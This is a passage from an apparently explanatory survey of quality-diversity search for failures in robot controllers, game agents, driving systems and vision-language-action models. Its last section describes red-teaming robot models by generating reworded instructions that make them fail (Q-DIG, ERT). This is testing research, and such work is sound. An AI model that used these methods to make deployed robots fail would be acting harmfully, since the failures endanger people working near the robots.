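They tried this on the joystick task and on a new one, in which a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The two can't work on the same package at once, so the robot guesses which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one. The objective is the time taken to finish all the packages, with a limit of 100 seconds.

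The search has two loops. In the inner loop, a quality-diversity algorithm fills a provisional archive using only the networks' predictions, which take little computation. In the outer loop, the system repairs some of those scenarios with a solver, simulates them, and adds the results to the real archive and to the networks' training data. If the networks wrongly predict that a scenario will cause a severe failure, the search favors that scenario, the simulation reveals the error, and the next round of training corrects it.

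Only 2 to 4% of scenarios landed in the exact cell the networks had predicted, and the average miss was 6 to 12 cells. The predictions were still good enough, because the scenarios spread over the grid when the researchers simulated them.

The search's score also needed a penalty for every repair. Without it, the search drifted towards placing packages far off the table, where the networks' predictions were meaningless, and none of the runs that used predictions could finish.

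The table gives the average QD-scores after 10,000 simulated scenarios. The first labelling grid used the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot assigned to a wrong package. The second used the length of the robot's path and the total waiting time. "With gradients" means the search also used the networks to calculate which small changes to a scenario would raise the predicted score or shift the measures.

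| Algorithm | Joystick | Labelling, first grid | Labelling, second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Predictions, no gradients | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Predictions with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

The maximum score on the joystick grid is 25,000, which requires a timeout in each of the 2,500 cells. MAP-Elites reached less than half of that, and the best method reached 86%. On the second labelling grid, MAP-Elites did about as well as the methods that use predictions. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to the measures, since small random changes to the packages' positions easily vary the length of the robot's path.

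The networks saved time only where simulation was slow. Searches that used the networks' predictions reached good scores in less wall-clock time on the labelling task, but on the joystick task, training and running the networks took longer than the simulations they replaced.

The joystick result also corrects the 2020 study, in which the combination of a steady user and widely separated bottles had looked safe. The newer searches found failures for that combination, while MAP-Elites again found none, so it had looked safe partly because the earlier search was too weak. But Nikolaidis reports that in an archive from the newer method, the timeouts stop once the objects are more than a certain distance apart, no matter how erratic the user is.

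### Failures at the labelling table

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four labelling scenarios with a real robot arm. A person copied the movements of the simulated human, and a camera-based sensor tracked the person's hand.

In the first, the person has just labelled package 1 and the robot has stamped package 3. The robot still has to stamp packages 1 and 2, and package 2 is nearer. For each package the person might want, the robot works out which other unstamped package is nearest. This is package 2 if the person wants package 1 or 3, and package 1 if the person wants package 2. Since package 2 is the answer in two of the three cases, the robot sets off for it. But the person is going there too, so the robot has to travel all the way back.

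In the second, the robot never gives a wrong package a probability above 0.3, but the team is still slow. The straight path between two parts of the table brings the arm close to hitting itself or reaching its joint limits, so it has to stop and plan again. The researchers chose the measure of wrong belief partly to find failures like this, which aren't caused by faulty inference, though neither measure involves the arm's joints.

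The third is nearly the opposite. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong package, which slows it down a little, but it would have gone to the same place anyway, so the mistake does the team very little harm. In the fourth, everything runs smoothly until only one package is left and both teammates need it.

The fourth scenario doesn't seem to be an inference failure, since the robot had interpreted the person's behavior correctly. The robot might have avoided it by planning an order that didn't leave both of them with the same last package. The simulated person also contributes because, regardless of what the robot does, it goes to the package whose label it has picked up.

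Bhatt and colleagues claim only that the recreations show the failures happen on a real arm if someone moves in this way. Finding out how often people move this way would take a very large user study, because the failures are rare, and the researchers would also have to protect participants from a robot that behaves unexpectedly. In a further experiment, they let the search change the simulated person's speed and rationality as well, within limits that kept the person from being absurdly slow or confused. The search found broadly the same kinds of failure.

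They also reversed the objective, as a game designer would, and looked for arrangements in which the team does well. In some, the packages were far enough apart for the robot to guess correctly, and in others they were so close together that a wrong guess hardly mattered. In one of the close arrangements, the robot gave a wrong package a probability of 0.8, but the team still finished in 31 seconds, compared with 38 seconds in an example with well-separated packages.

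Some of the failures found during development came from errors in the simulation. The file that described the arm was slightly wrong, so the simulated arm couldn't reach some places the real one could. The team failed every time a package was in one of those places, and a search for long completion times was bound to find such cases. The researchers corrected the file. Restricting objects to reachable positions, as the 2020 study did, works only if the simulated arm has the same reach as the real one.

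## Learned policies in mazes, football and simulated driving

Fontaine and Nikolaidis could explain why their robot arm stopped at the wrong bottle by reading its human-written code. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, usually produces a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers. After a failure, a tester has no formula to inspect, but can still look for patterns among the failures or watch what a different policy does in the same situation.

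### Agents that memorised their levels

Game researchers had already seen how narrow learned agents can be. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on four arcade-style games, including a version of *Zelda*. Some agents trained on one or four human-designed levels, and others got a newly generated level each time they played. In the "progressive" version, the generator's difficulty setting started at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

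The table gives average *Zelda* scores after 60 million training steps.

| Trained on | Human level 0 | Human level 4 | Hard generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels, progressive | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Highest possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent that practised on level 0 nearly mastered it, but on level 4 it did worse than an agent making random moves. Justesen and colleagues suspect that such agents merely memorise sequences of actions. Training on generated levels helped agents generalise, though mostly to other levels from the same generator. In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, the progressively trained agent won 57% of its games on hard generated levels and none on the five human-designed ones.

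Impossible levels are unlikely to explain these results, because the generators follow rules meant to make every level playable. An agent's score on familiar levels is a poor guide to how it will do on other levels, and a few hand-made test levels may not reveal the problem.

### Mazes for a trained agent

In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) searched for test levels automatically. They tested an agent trained with ACCEL, which keeps generating new mazes on which the agent's regret is high. They picked the best of four such agents. It always reached the goal in three human-designed test mazes.

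The new mazes were grids of 16 by 16 squares. The agent saw only a 5 by 5 area around itself and had 648 steps to find the goal. The objective was 1 if a maze was solvable and 0 if it wasn't. The two measures were the number of wall squares and the agent's average path length over 50 runs. The second measure showed failure, because an average of 648 meant that the agent never reached the goal.

An impossible maze can't stay in the archive permanently the way the walled-off Mario level would, because it scores 0 and any solvable maze in the same cell replaces it. The archive also covers the whole range from mazes the agent solves quickly to mazes it never solves.

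A shortest-path calculation placed the start and the goal on the two empty squares that were furthest apart. An optimal agent that knows the whole map can finish any maze of this size within 648 steps, so the test is fair for such an agent, but a policy with the agent's narrow view may not always be able to succeed. Bhatt and colleagues themselves chose the measures, to get mazes that looked different and varied in difficulty.

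### Why it helped to predict where the agent goes

To run fewer simulations, Bhatt and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the results, as some of them later did for the labelling robot. Predicting the path length directly from a maze's layout is hard, because one extra wall can send the agent round in circles. So one network first predicted an "occupancy grid", the number of times the agent will visit each square. A second network then used the maze and this grid to predict the objective and the measures.

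The path length is proportional to the total number of visits, so once the grid is roughly right, calculating the path length is mostly addition. The grid also contains more information to learn from. If an agent spends 600 steps shuffling between four squares in a corner, the path length shows only that it failed, while the grid also shows where it got stuck.

Bhatt and colleagues combined the grid with a second change. They simulated one maze from each block of 48 cells in the provisional archive that the predictions filled, rather than every maze. This let them retrain the networks about 220 times during a run instead of six or seven. The table shows the average error in the predicted path length.

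| | All mazes simulated | One per block simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Without the occupancy grid | 157.7 | 151.5 |
| With the occupancy grid | 95.1 | 96.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement in this prediction came from the grid. With both changes, the search needed about 34,000 simulations to match the QD-score that MAP-Elites reached after 100,000. It eventually filled 40% of the archive, while MAP-Elites filled about 25%. The prediction error of 97 steps is still large, and only 0.06% of the mazes landed exactly in the predicted cell.

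The grid was much less useful on Mario levels, where one measure was the number of jumps. The grid records how often the program visits each square but not the order of the visits, and jumps depend on that order.

Maze runs that simulated one maze per block took about 30 hours, while those that simulated every maze took four to five. A maze simulation lasts only 3.5 seconds on average, so the frequent retraining added more time than the skipped simulations saved.

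One maze in the archive has hardly any walls, yet the agent stays in the top half until time runs out. In another, full of walls and dead ends, the agent reaches the goal. A person designing test mazes would probably have expected the opposite. Bhatt and colleagues describe the failure but don't identify its cause, which can't be determined from the archive alone. They ran all their tests in simulation.

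### Football positions and regret

Google Research Football is a football simulator with eleven players a side. A team called TiZero learned to play it over 45 days on many machines and beat earlier learned teams by a large margin. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method they called MADRID to look for situations in which TiZero plays badly.

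A test consists of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play continues for at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game, and stops if someone scores. A team gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if there is no goal.

To avoid favouring hopeless positions, such as an opponent with the ball in front of an open goal, Samvelyan and colleagues maximised regret:

regret = result of the best possible team against TiZero − result of TiZero against TiZero

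Nobody has the best possible team, so they replaced it with a reference policy that may be much weaker. Both matches start from the same position, with TiZero as the opponent. The possible outcomes include these:

| Reference policy | TiZero in its place | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | No goal | 1 |
| No goal | Concedes | 1 |
| Scores | Concedes | 2 |
| Concedes | Concedes | 0 |
| Concedes | No goal | −1 |

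A hopeless position gives 0, as an unusable kitchen does in the *Overcooked* search. In that search, however, the better robot knew what the human wanted, whereas most reference policies here are earlier versions of TiZero, saved during training, that receive the same information as the final version. When one of these earlier versions scores where the final version doesn't, it can't be because it had more information.

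Regret could still come from a weakness in either TiZero's attack or its defence. The opponent is also TiZero, so a reference policy may score because it attacks better than TiZero would, or because TiZero's defenders respond poorly to its unfamiliar style, and someone has to watch the match to tell which.

### When the reference policy is weak

The best possible team would do at least as well as any reference policy, so TiZero's true regret can't be smaller than the gap between it and a reference policy. A large gap is good evidence of a mistake, but a small gap may mean either that TiZero played well or that the reference policy played just as badly.

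Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies: 48 saved versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots (easy, medium and hard). Each had its own archive, which divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. The search found larger regret when the reference was a later, stronger version of TiZero. The built-in bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training.

Weak reference policies were still useful. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored about 70% of the time, and most of the other matches ended without a goal. Such positions are rare, since average regret on randomly generated positions was slightly below zero. A version of the search that kept an archive but always drew new random positions did nearly as well at first, then fell behind because it never built on the positions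 it had found.

The bots also exposed TiZero's habits by passing to teammates with a better chance of scoring, which TiZero is reluctant to do, and by shooting promptly where TiZero hesitates. A weak policy with different habits can therefore reveal mistakes that a stronger but similar policy would share. However, a mistake that TiZero made throughout its training and that the bots also make produces no regret, so these reference policies cannot reveal it.

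The estimates can also be too high. Shots in the game have partly random outcomes, and each estimate averages only four repetitions, so a search that keeps the highest value in every cell will tend to keep some estimates that are high by chance.

### What TiZero did wrong

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret and described eleven kinds of mistake. TiZero passes to players who are clearly offside, while the reference policy keeps the ball, runs at the goal and scores. In some positions TiZero shoots into its own goal. In others, all its players except one attacker run back to defend while the ball is near the opponents' goal.

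Watching two policies play from the same starting position partly makes up for the missing code. TiZero's players always sprint, which seems to cause two of their mistakes. They shoot while sprinting and miss easy chances that the reference policy converts after slowing down, and three of their defenders fail to stop an opponent who walks past with the ball. This comparison explains the failures in terms of behaviour, but not why training produced the habit or how to remove it. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest further training on the positions they found, but leave this to future work.

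They chose the ball's position as the measure because it covers both attack and defence. It is easy to understand, but two cells on opposite sides of the pitch may contain the same mistake. Nothing in the method keeps the players in formations that occur in real matches. The search starts from players scattered at random and shifts them a little at a time, so we can't tell from the archive how often TiZero would make these mistakes in a full game. The whole study took place in the football simulator.

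### A route through software testing

Software testers arrived at a similar method separately. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) took MAP-Elites from Mouret and Clune and cited none of the work on Mario, *Overcooked* or the robot arm. Their work still had links to games, though. Gambi had co-written a 2019 paper on testing self-driving cars with "search-based procedural content generation", and their driving simulator was a research version of the commercial game *BeamNG.drive*.

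They tested two neural networks, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning. One recognises handwritten digits and classified 99.8% of the standard test images correctly. The other steers a simulated car from camera images and was trained to imitate the simulator's autopilot.

For the digits, the search started from images of a 5, converted each into a set of curves and shifted the points that define them. It tried to minimise

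margin = confidence in "5" − highest confidence in any other digit

If the network gives 0.55 to "5" and 0.40 to "6", the margin is 0.15. If a thicker stroke changes these to 0.30 and 0.62, the margin is −0.32 and the network has misclassified the image. For driving, the search varied the road's shape to minimise half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the lane's centre. A negative value means the car has left its lane.

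Unlike game levels, these tests have objectives that measure how close the network came to failing, so the search can make progress before it finds a failure.

### Choosing the measures by labelling examples

Zohdinasab and colleagues were more systematic than most in choosing their measures. They looked through sample images and roads, wrote down the features that seemed to distinguish them, and rated each example. For 630 digits, the features were boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (gaps in the stroke) and rotation. They then looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The correlation with the ratings was 0.90 for the best discontinuity formula, 0.67 for the number of bright pixels as a measure of boldness, and 0.43 for the best rotation formula. No formula matched the smoothness ratings, so they dropped that feature.

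This procedure gives some assurance that the measures correspond to what people see, but those people were the researchers, who may have noticed different things than the network's eventual users would.

They compared DeepHyperion with two existing testing tools, giving each the same computing time. On digits, DeepHyperion found between 1,163 and 7,292 failures per run on average, depending on the measures, while the other two found 43 and 111. On roads, it found 140 to 213, while the only other tool that could be used there found about 5. Many of DeepHyperion's failures were alike, and those on roads occupied only about 10 to 53 cells of the grids. The other tool used on roads also had a different aim, which was to find pairs of similar inputs where one succeeds and the other fails.

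To help developers understand the failures, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated what share of the generated inputs in each cell failed. Thin, left-leaning digits, for example, were very likely to be misread. Because the generated inputs descend from earlier near-failures, these shares probably overstate the risk for ordinary handwriting.

The clearest results on roads came from two measures of the car's behaviour: how much the steering varied and how close the car kept to the centre of its lane. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behaviour may characterise failures better than road shape does. I think this is partly circular, because the objective is also based on distance from the centre. A car that drives near the edge of its lane is more likely to leave it, and a developer would still want to know which roads cause this.

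### Is it still a 5?

For a test to count as fair in DeepHyperion, a digit's curves had to stay inside the image, and a road had to fit inside a square, start and end at different points, and not cross itself. These rules allow a bend that no car could take at the speed it was travelling. The simulator's autopilot, which works out the best steering from full knowledge of the road, could have been run on the failing roads to check that they were drivable, but Zohdinasab and colleagues describe using it only for training.

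A search that alters images of digits risks changing the correct label. A 5 whose lower part closes into a loop looks like a 6, so a network that labels it a 6 is correct. The search rewards this kind of change, and Zohdinasab and colleagues noticed bold images of this sort in their archive.

Two of them, Riccio and Tonella (2022), later examined the problem with the help of 220 people in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They tested five generators, including DeepJanus, which represents digits by the same kind of curves as DeepHyperion. Two people judged each image, and the figures leave out images on which they disagreed about whether there was a digit at all. All of the handwritten digits from DeepJanus were recognisable, and 93% were still a 5. When they used the same curves on photographs of house numbers, 61% of the resulting images were recognisable,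 and only 9% of those were still a 5.

Another generator, Sinvad, produced house numbers of which 90% were recognisable, but again only 9% of these had kept their original digit. A test can therefore look realistic and still be unfair. The 93% is reassuring for DeepHyperion's handwritten digits, but Riccio and Tonella did not test DeepHyperion itself. Its images may have changed more, because it keeps searching each cell for a worse failure after finding one.

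Both networks were tested only on a computer. Zohdinasab and colleagues did not recreate any failing road for a real car, whereas Fontaine and Nikolaidis had recreated their failures on a real robot arm.

### From classifiers to learned policies

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues brought the software-testing approach to reinforcement learning in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They describe their work as the first to frame policy testing as a quality-diversity problem, although Bhatt and colleagues had already run such a search against a learned maze agent. The two communities evidently developed similar ideas without much contact.

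The study compared MAP-Elites with random testing and MDPFuzz, a tool built for testing policies, on three standard tasks. Each method had 5,000 tests. The table shows how many more or fewer failures MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz found than random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +17% |
| Moon landing | up to +206% | about the same |
| Taxi on a grid | up to +12% | −27% |

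The search's objective was to minimise the policy's total reward. Mazouni and colleagues took the measures for the walker and the lander from earlier studies. On the walker, MAP-Elites beat random testing with each of four pairs of measures, by 11.5% to 30% depending on the pair. The walker's obstacles stand far enough apart that an ideal policy could pass them all, so Mazouni and colleagues treat every course as solvable, an assumption they took from MDPFuzz, and they did not require a second policy to complete the courses where the first one fell.

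### Driving and game agents in 2025 and 2026

Work on game agents has moved towards evolving both sides of a contest. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) extends MAP-Elites in this direction and cites MADRID as a predecessor.

In driving, several recent methods search for failures first and then group them with a clustering algorithm, instead of using a grid of chosen measures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), for instance, groups failing runs by the path the agent took and counts the groups. The designer doesn't have to name the important differences in advance, but the grouping still depends on which data the algorithm compares.

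*Dynasto* (2026) clusters about 200 distinct failures of each driving system into about 12 patterns. Its researchers also watched the recordings and confirmed that unsafe driving by the tested car had caused the failures. This check is stricter than DeepHyperion's rules about road shapes, but it still requires human reviewers.

Predicting test results to avoid running some simulations has also become common. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast, simple driving simulator with a slow, detailed one, and trains a classifier on tests run in both. It found failures up to three times as fast as using the detailed simulator alone. Including the time to prepare the classifier, each validated failure took 62 seconds, compared with 99 for a method that uses predictions alone to guide the search. Checking failures in a second simulator is better than not checking them, but it doesn't show that they would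 happen on a real road.

Better predictions don't always lead to a better search. *DreamTest* (2026) uses networks that predict how a simulated world will respond to the agent, and found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest competing method on three tasks. On one of them, a small simulated car called DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm using these predictions found about 37 failures per run, but 33 were exact repeats because the algorithm stayed close to known failures. Simply ranking candidate tests by the same predictions found about 12 new failures instead of 4. Less accurate networks also helped the genetic algorithm, since their errors pushed it into new areas.

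Simple methods remain competitive. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) presents a method that spreads tests out and starts at the extremes of the allowed settings, where failures are often more likely. On three tasks, the method was consistently among the fastest of five to find a first failure, and its tests were the most varied.

Most of these results are counts of failures, but a developer also needs to know whether those failures help improve the policy. *SPHINX* (2026) points out that varied driving scenarios aren't necessarily useful for retraining the policy that failed in them.

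## Vision-language-action robot models

By 2026, researchers were turning quality-diversity search on a new kind of learned policy, and they wanted the failures largely in order to retrain it. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", into robot movements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, express this as

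aₜ = π(oₜ, l)

where oₜ is the camera image at time t, l is the instruction, aₜ is the robot's next action and π is the model. The instruction normally stays fixed during a task while the image keeps changing. An action might shift the gripper slightly or set new angles for the arm's joints.

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a network trained on internet images and text, then training it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. *Colosseum V2* (2026) traces these models from PaLM-E and RT-2 through OpenVLA to π0.5. Developers hope the internet training will help a robot cope with objects and phrases that its demonstrations never included. Demonstrations are expensive because people have to operate real robots, so even large collections cover only some of the possible object positions, lighting conditions and camera angles.

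When such a model fails, developers mostly try to correct it by fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples.

### High scores and small changes

Most tests of these models take place in simulation, and the usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, good models succeed almost every time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that success rates above 90% drop sharply when the objects start in different places or the task changes slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts, while its predecessor π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded.

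Some changes to a task's setup lower success rates much more than others. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with a new background and 88.7% with new lighting, but only 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% when the robot started in a different position. Newer models do better on the same benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, but only 60.9% with a moved camera.

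Training on varied scenes can help a lot. According to *CogACT2* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 47.9% of attempts on randomised scenes after training only on clean ones, and in 76.8% after training on both. Success on clean scenes also rose, from 73.1% to 82.7%, so part of the gain may come from more training data.

The designers of these benchmarks chose the changes in advance, without targeting any one model's weaknesses. A search can look for scenes where a particular model performs poorly, and developers can then train the model on those scenes.

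### Q-DEG: a search over scenes

Zhao and colleagues applied their method, Q-DEG ("Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation"), to LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks in which the robot must pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

Twenty-five numbers describe a scene. Six set the camera's position and direction, three set the position of the light, three set the background colour of the table, and three set the colour of reflected highlights. The remaining ten set the positions of objects on the table.

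The instruction never changes, so moving the objects can make it no longer match the scene. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, and the search moves the plate to the other end of the table, no bowl fits the description. A solver similar to the one for Zelda levels then moves the objects only as far as needed to put the bowl close to the plate again.

The model attempts each scene four times. The objective is the share of attempts that fail, but a scene scores zero if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues want scenes that are difficult but possible for this model, and they treat one success as evidence that a scene is possible, although with four attempts luck will decide some cases. They also need the successful attempts because they later train the model on them.

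The archive is a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The search assigns each scene to a cell using two numbers that summarise the network's internal activations at the start of an attempt. It therefore looks for scenes that produce different activations, even if a person would describe them the same way.

The failure rate can take only four values (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), so many scenes tie. Zhao and colleagues therefore use CMA-MAE, the algorithm with a slowly rising threshold in each cell. A scene's value is its failure rate minus the cell's current threshold, minus a penalty for the size of any repair. For example, a scene that fails three times out of four, in a cell with a threshold of 0.30 and with a repair penalty of 0.05, has a value of 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.40. When no new scene exceeds its cell's threshold, the search restarts from the hardest scene in some filled cell.

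### Hundreds of failures

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of attempts at the default tasks, OpenVLA-OFT in 96.2%, and π0-FAST, another relative of π0.5, in 96.8%.

The experiments compared Q-DEG with two simpler methods. "Randomization" draws random scenes close to the default ones. CMA-ES, the single-objective optimiser from the Mario study, looks for high failure rates and ignores variety. All three methods used the same 25 numbers, the same repair and the same budget of 3,200 attempts. That is enough for 800 scenes, so Q-DEG could fill at most 8% of its 10,000 cells.

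Each method found hundreds of scenes in which a model failed some but not all of its four attempts. Randomization found relatively few for the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, because its scenes stayed close to the originals. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found the most for π0.5, the hardest model to make fail. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to stepping stones, the same effect that Mouret and Clune saw when they traced the ancestry of their elites.

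To compare variety, Zhao and colleagues passed the first camera image of each scene through DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and measured how far apart the outputs were. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for all three models. This check is fairly independent because the search diversified its scenes using the robot model's activations, not DINOv2.

### Training a model on its own successes

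For each scene with mixed results, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest successful attempt and trained the model to imitate it, so no person had to demonstrate the task. They added 10% of the original training data so that the model would lose less of its earlier ability, and they set aside a fifth of each method's scenes for testing.

The table gives success rates in percent. The last three columns are copies of the model fine-tuned on scenes from each method.

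| Model and test scenes | Original model | Randomization | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0-FAST** | | | | |
| Default tasks | 96.80 | 68.60 | 82.60 | 89.60 |
| From randomization | 29.15 | 39.40 | 37.79 | 48.73 |
| From CMA-ES | 27.90 | 38.46 | 24.81 | 29.82 |
| From Q-DEG | 54.83 | 51.28 | 36.89 | 56.13 |
| **OpenVLA-OFT** | | | | |
| Default tasks | 96.20 | 94.80 | 86.70 | 93.80 |
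| From randomization | 56.25 | 82.29 | 68.75 | 78.13 |
| From CMA-ES | 45.75 | 52.52 | 48.27 | 75.79 |
| From Q-DEG | 47.19 | 50.77 | 55.61 | 69.13 |
| **π0.5** | | | | |
| Default tasks | 98.40 | 85.60 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| From randomization | 77.38 | 77.98 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
| From CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
| From Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 70.45 | 81.81 |

The largest gain is in the bottom row, where fine-tuning with Q-DEG raised π0.5 from 38.03% to 81.81%. These test scenes came from the same search as the training scenes, so the two sets are probably similar. On scenes from CMA-ES, the same fine-tuning raised π0.5 only from 54.98% to 58.00%.

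The OpenVLA-OFT results are better evidence that variety helps. CMA-ES and Q-DEG found similar numbers of scenes for this model, so the amount of training data was probably similar too. Yet on scenes from CMA-ES, the copy trained with Q-DEG reached 75.79%, while the copy trained with CMA-ES reached only 48.27%. For π0.5, Q-DEG also supplied more scenes, so the table can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

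Q-DEG hardly helped π0-FAST on Q-DEG's own test scenes, where the success rate rose from 54.83% to 56.13%. Zhao and colleagues give no error margins for these figures, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. They describe the improvement across models as consistent. Every model did improve, but by different amounts. The other two methods lowered π0-FAST's success rate on those scenes and on average over the four test sets. Training this model to imitate its own successes seems to have been risky, whichever method chose the scenes.

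Every fine-tuned copy got worse at the default tasks. With Q-DEG, π0-FAST lost 7.2 points, OpenVLA-OFT lost 2.4 and π0.5 lost 2.8. Zhao and colleagues write that Q-DEG causes less forgetting than the other methods. That holds for π0-FAST and π0.5, but OpenVLA-OFT lost only 1.4 points with randomization. Because of these losses, the original model might be the better choice for a robot that will work in a kitchen much like the training scenes.

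Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling scenes evenly across the allowed range, instead of near the defaults. Most of these scenes were so strange that the models failed every attempt. A tester who counted every failure would therefore have rated this method highly. But out of 3,200 attempts, uniform sampling produced no usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and about 179 for π0.5, averaged over three trials.

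They fine-tuned only π0.5 on the uniform scenes and consider the result at best comparable to randomization, which seems a little harsh. The fine-tuned model scored 94.00% on the default tasks and 76.79%, 60.19% and 71.67% on the three sets of difficult scenes, in table order. The average across all four is about 75.7%, compared with 68.7% for randomization and 80.9% for Q-DEG. Sampling widely and keeping the scenes with mixed results therefore brought more than half of Q-DEG's improvement for a strong model, but was useless for the weaker ones.

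### Twenty attempts per task on a real arm

The physical test used a Kinova arm and two tasks, grabbing the bowl at the centre of the table and grabbing the bowl next to the plate. Zhao and colleagues built both tasks in simulation, recorded 40 demonstrations of each there, and trained π0.5 on them. They then ran each search in simulation with a budget of 832 attempts and fine-tuned the model on the successes. The comparison model got the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so any difference should come from the scenes rather than longer training.

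Each of the four models had 20 attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The robot did not have to lift the bowl, so this mainly tests whether it can find the right place.

The arm reached the target bowl more consistently after fine-tuning with Q-DEG than with the alternatives. Models trained without Q-DEG often moved the gripper to the same wrong spot. In the second task, for example, the comparison model tended to move to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the one trained with CMA-ES often ended up to the lower right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models had learned fixed locations from their training scenes instead of learning to locate the bowl.

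Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If it succeeds in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The pattern of wrong spots is still informative, because random errors would not keep occurring in the same place.

### Q-DIG: a search over instructions

A robot can also fail because someone words a request in an unfamiliar way. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the scene fixed and vary the instruction. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Their method, Q-DIG, which shares several authors with Q-DEG, has an archive of eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as step-by-step instructions, casual speech or heavy use of adverbs. They took five styles from earlier work and added three after looking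 at instructions that had caused failures.

In each round, Q-DIG picks an instruction from the archive and a target style. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text, uses a picture of the scene to write ten new instructions in that style. The robot model attempts the task several times with each one. GPT-4o then classifies the style of each instruction, which may differ from the target, and the instruction competes for the cell for that style as in MAP-Elites.

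The score is the variance of the outcomes, which is highest when half of the attempts fail. The values in a sample archive fit the formula 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of failed attempts. Q-DEG also gives nothing for total failure, but it prefers scenes just short of that. Applied to four attempts, the two rules compare like this:

| Failed attempts out of four | Q-DEG's score | Q-DIG's score |
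|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Other researchers have tried to lower the success rate as far as possible. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (2026) reports instructions that cut average success from 93.33% to 5.85%. This result is more alarming, but an instruction that never works may be one the robot could not reasonably have followed.

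Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with two alternatives. "Rephrase" has a language model reword the instruction without showing it the scene. Embodied Red Teaming (ERT) shows the language model the scene and the instructions that have caused the most failures so far, but no list of styles. Q-DIG's instructions covered 97% of the styles on LIBERO tasks, compared with 36% for Rephrase and 33% for ERT. This was expected because only Q-DIG targets those eight styles. The three methods scored about equally on one standard measure of how much the wording varied, and Q-DIG scored higher on another.

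Forty people also ranked the instructions by how human-like they were. Q-DIG's came first, with an average rank of 1.67, compared with 2.10 for Rephrase and 2.24 for ERT. When participants rated each instruction separately, Q-DIG's were significantly better than ERT's but not significantly better than Rephrase's. Participants judged how natural the wording was, not whether the instructions still asked for the same task.

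### Mixed results from new wordings

Fine-tuning is easier with new instructions than with new scenes. Q-DEG needs a new successful example to imitate when the bowl moves, because the movement in the old demonstration is now wrong. Srikanth and colleagues changed only the wording, so they could attach the new instructions to existing demonstrations. They generated ten instructions per task, used eight for training and kept two for testing.

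The table gives success rates in percent on another group of LIBERO tasks. GR00T N1.6 is an NVIDIA model. "All instructions" is the average success rate across the original instruction and the unseen ones from all three methods.

| Model and test instructions | Before fine-tuning | Rephrase | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenVLA-OFT** | | | | |
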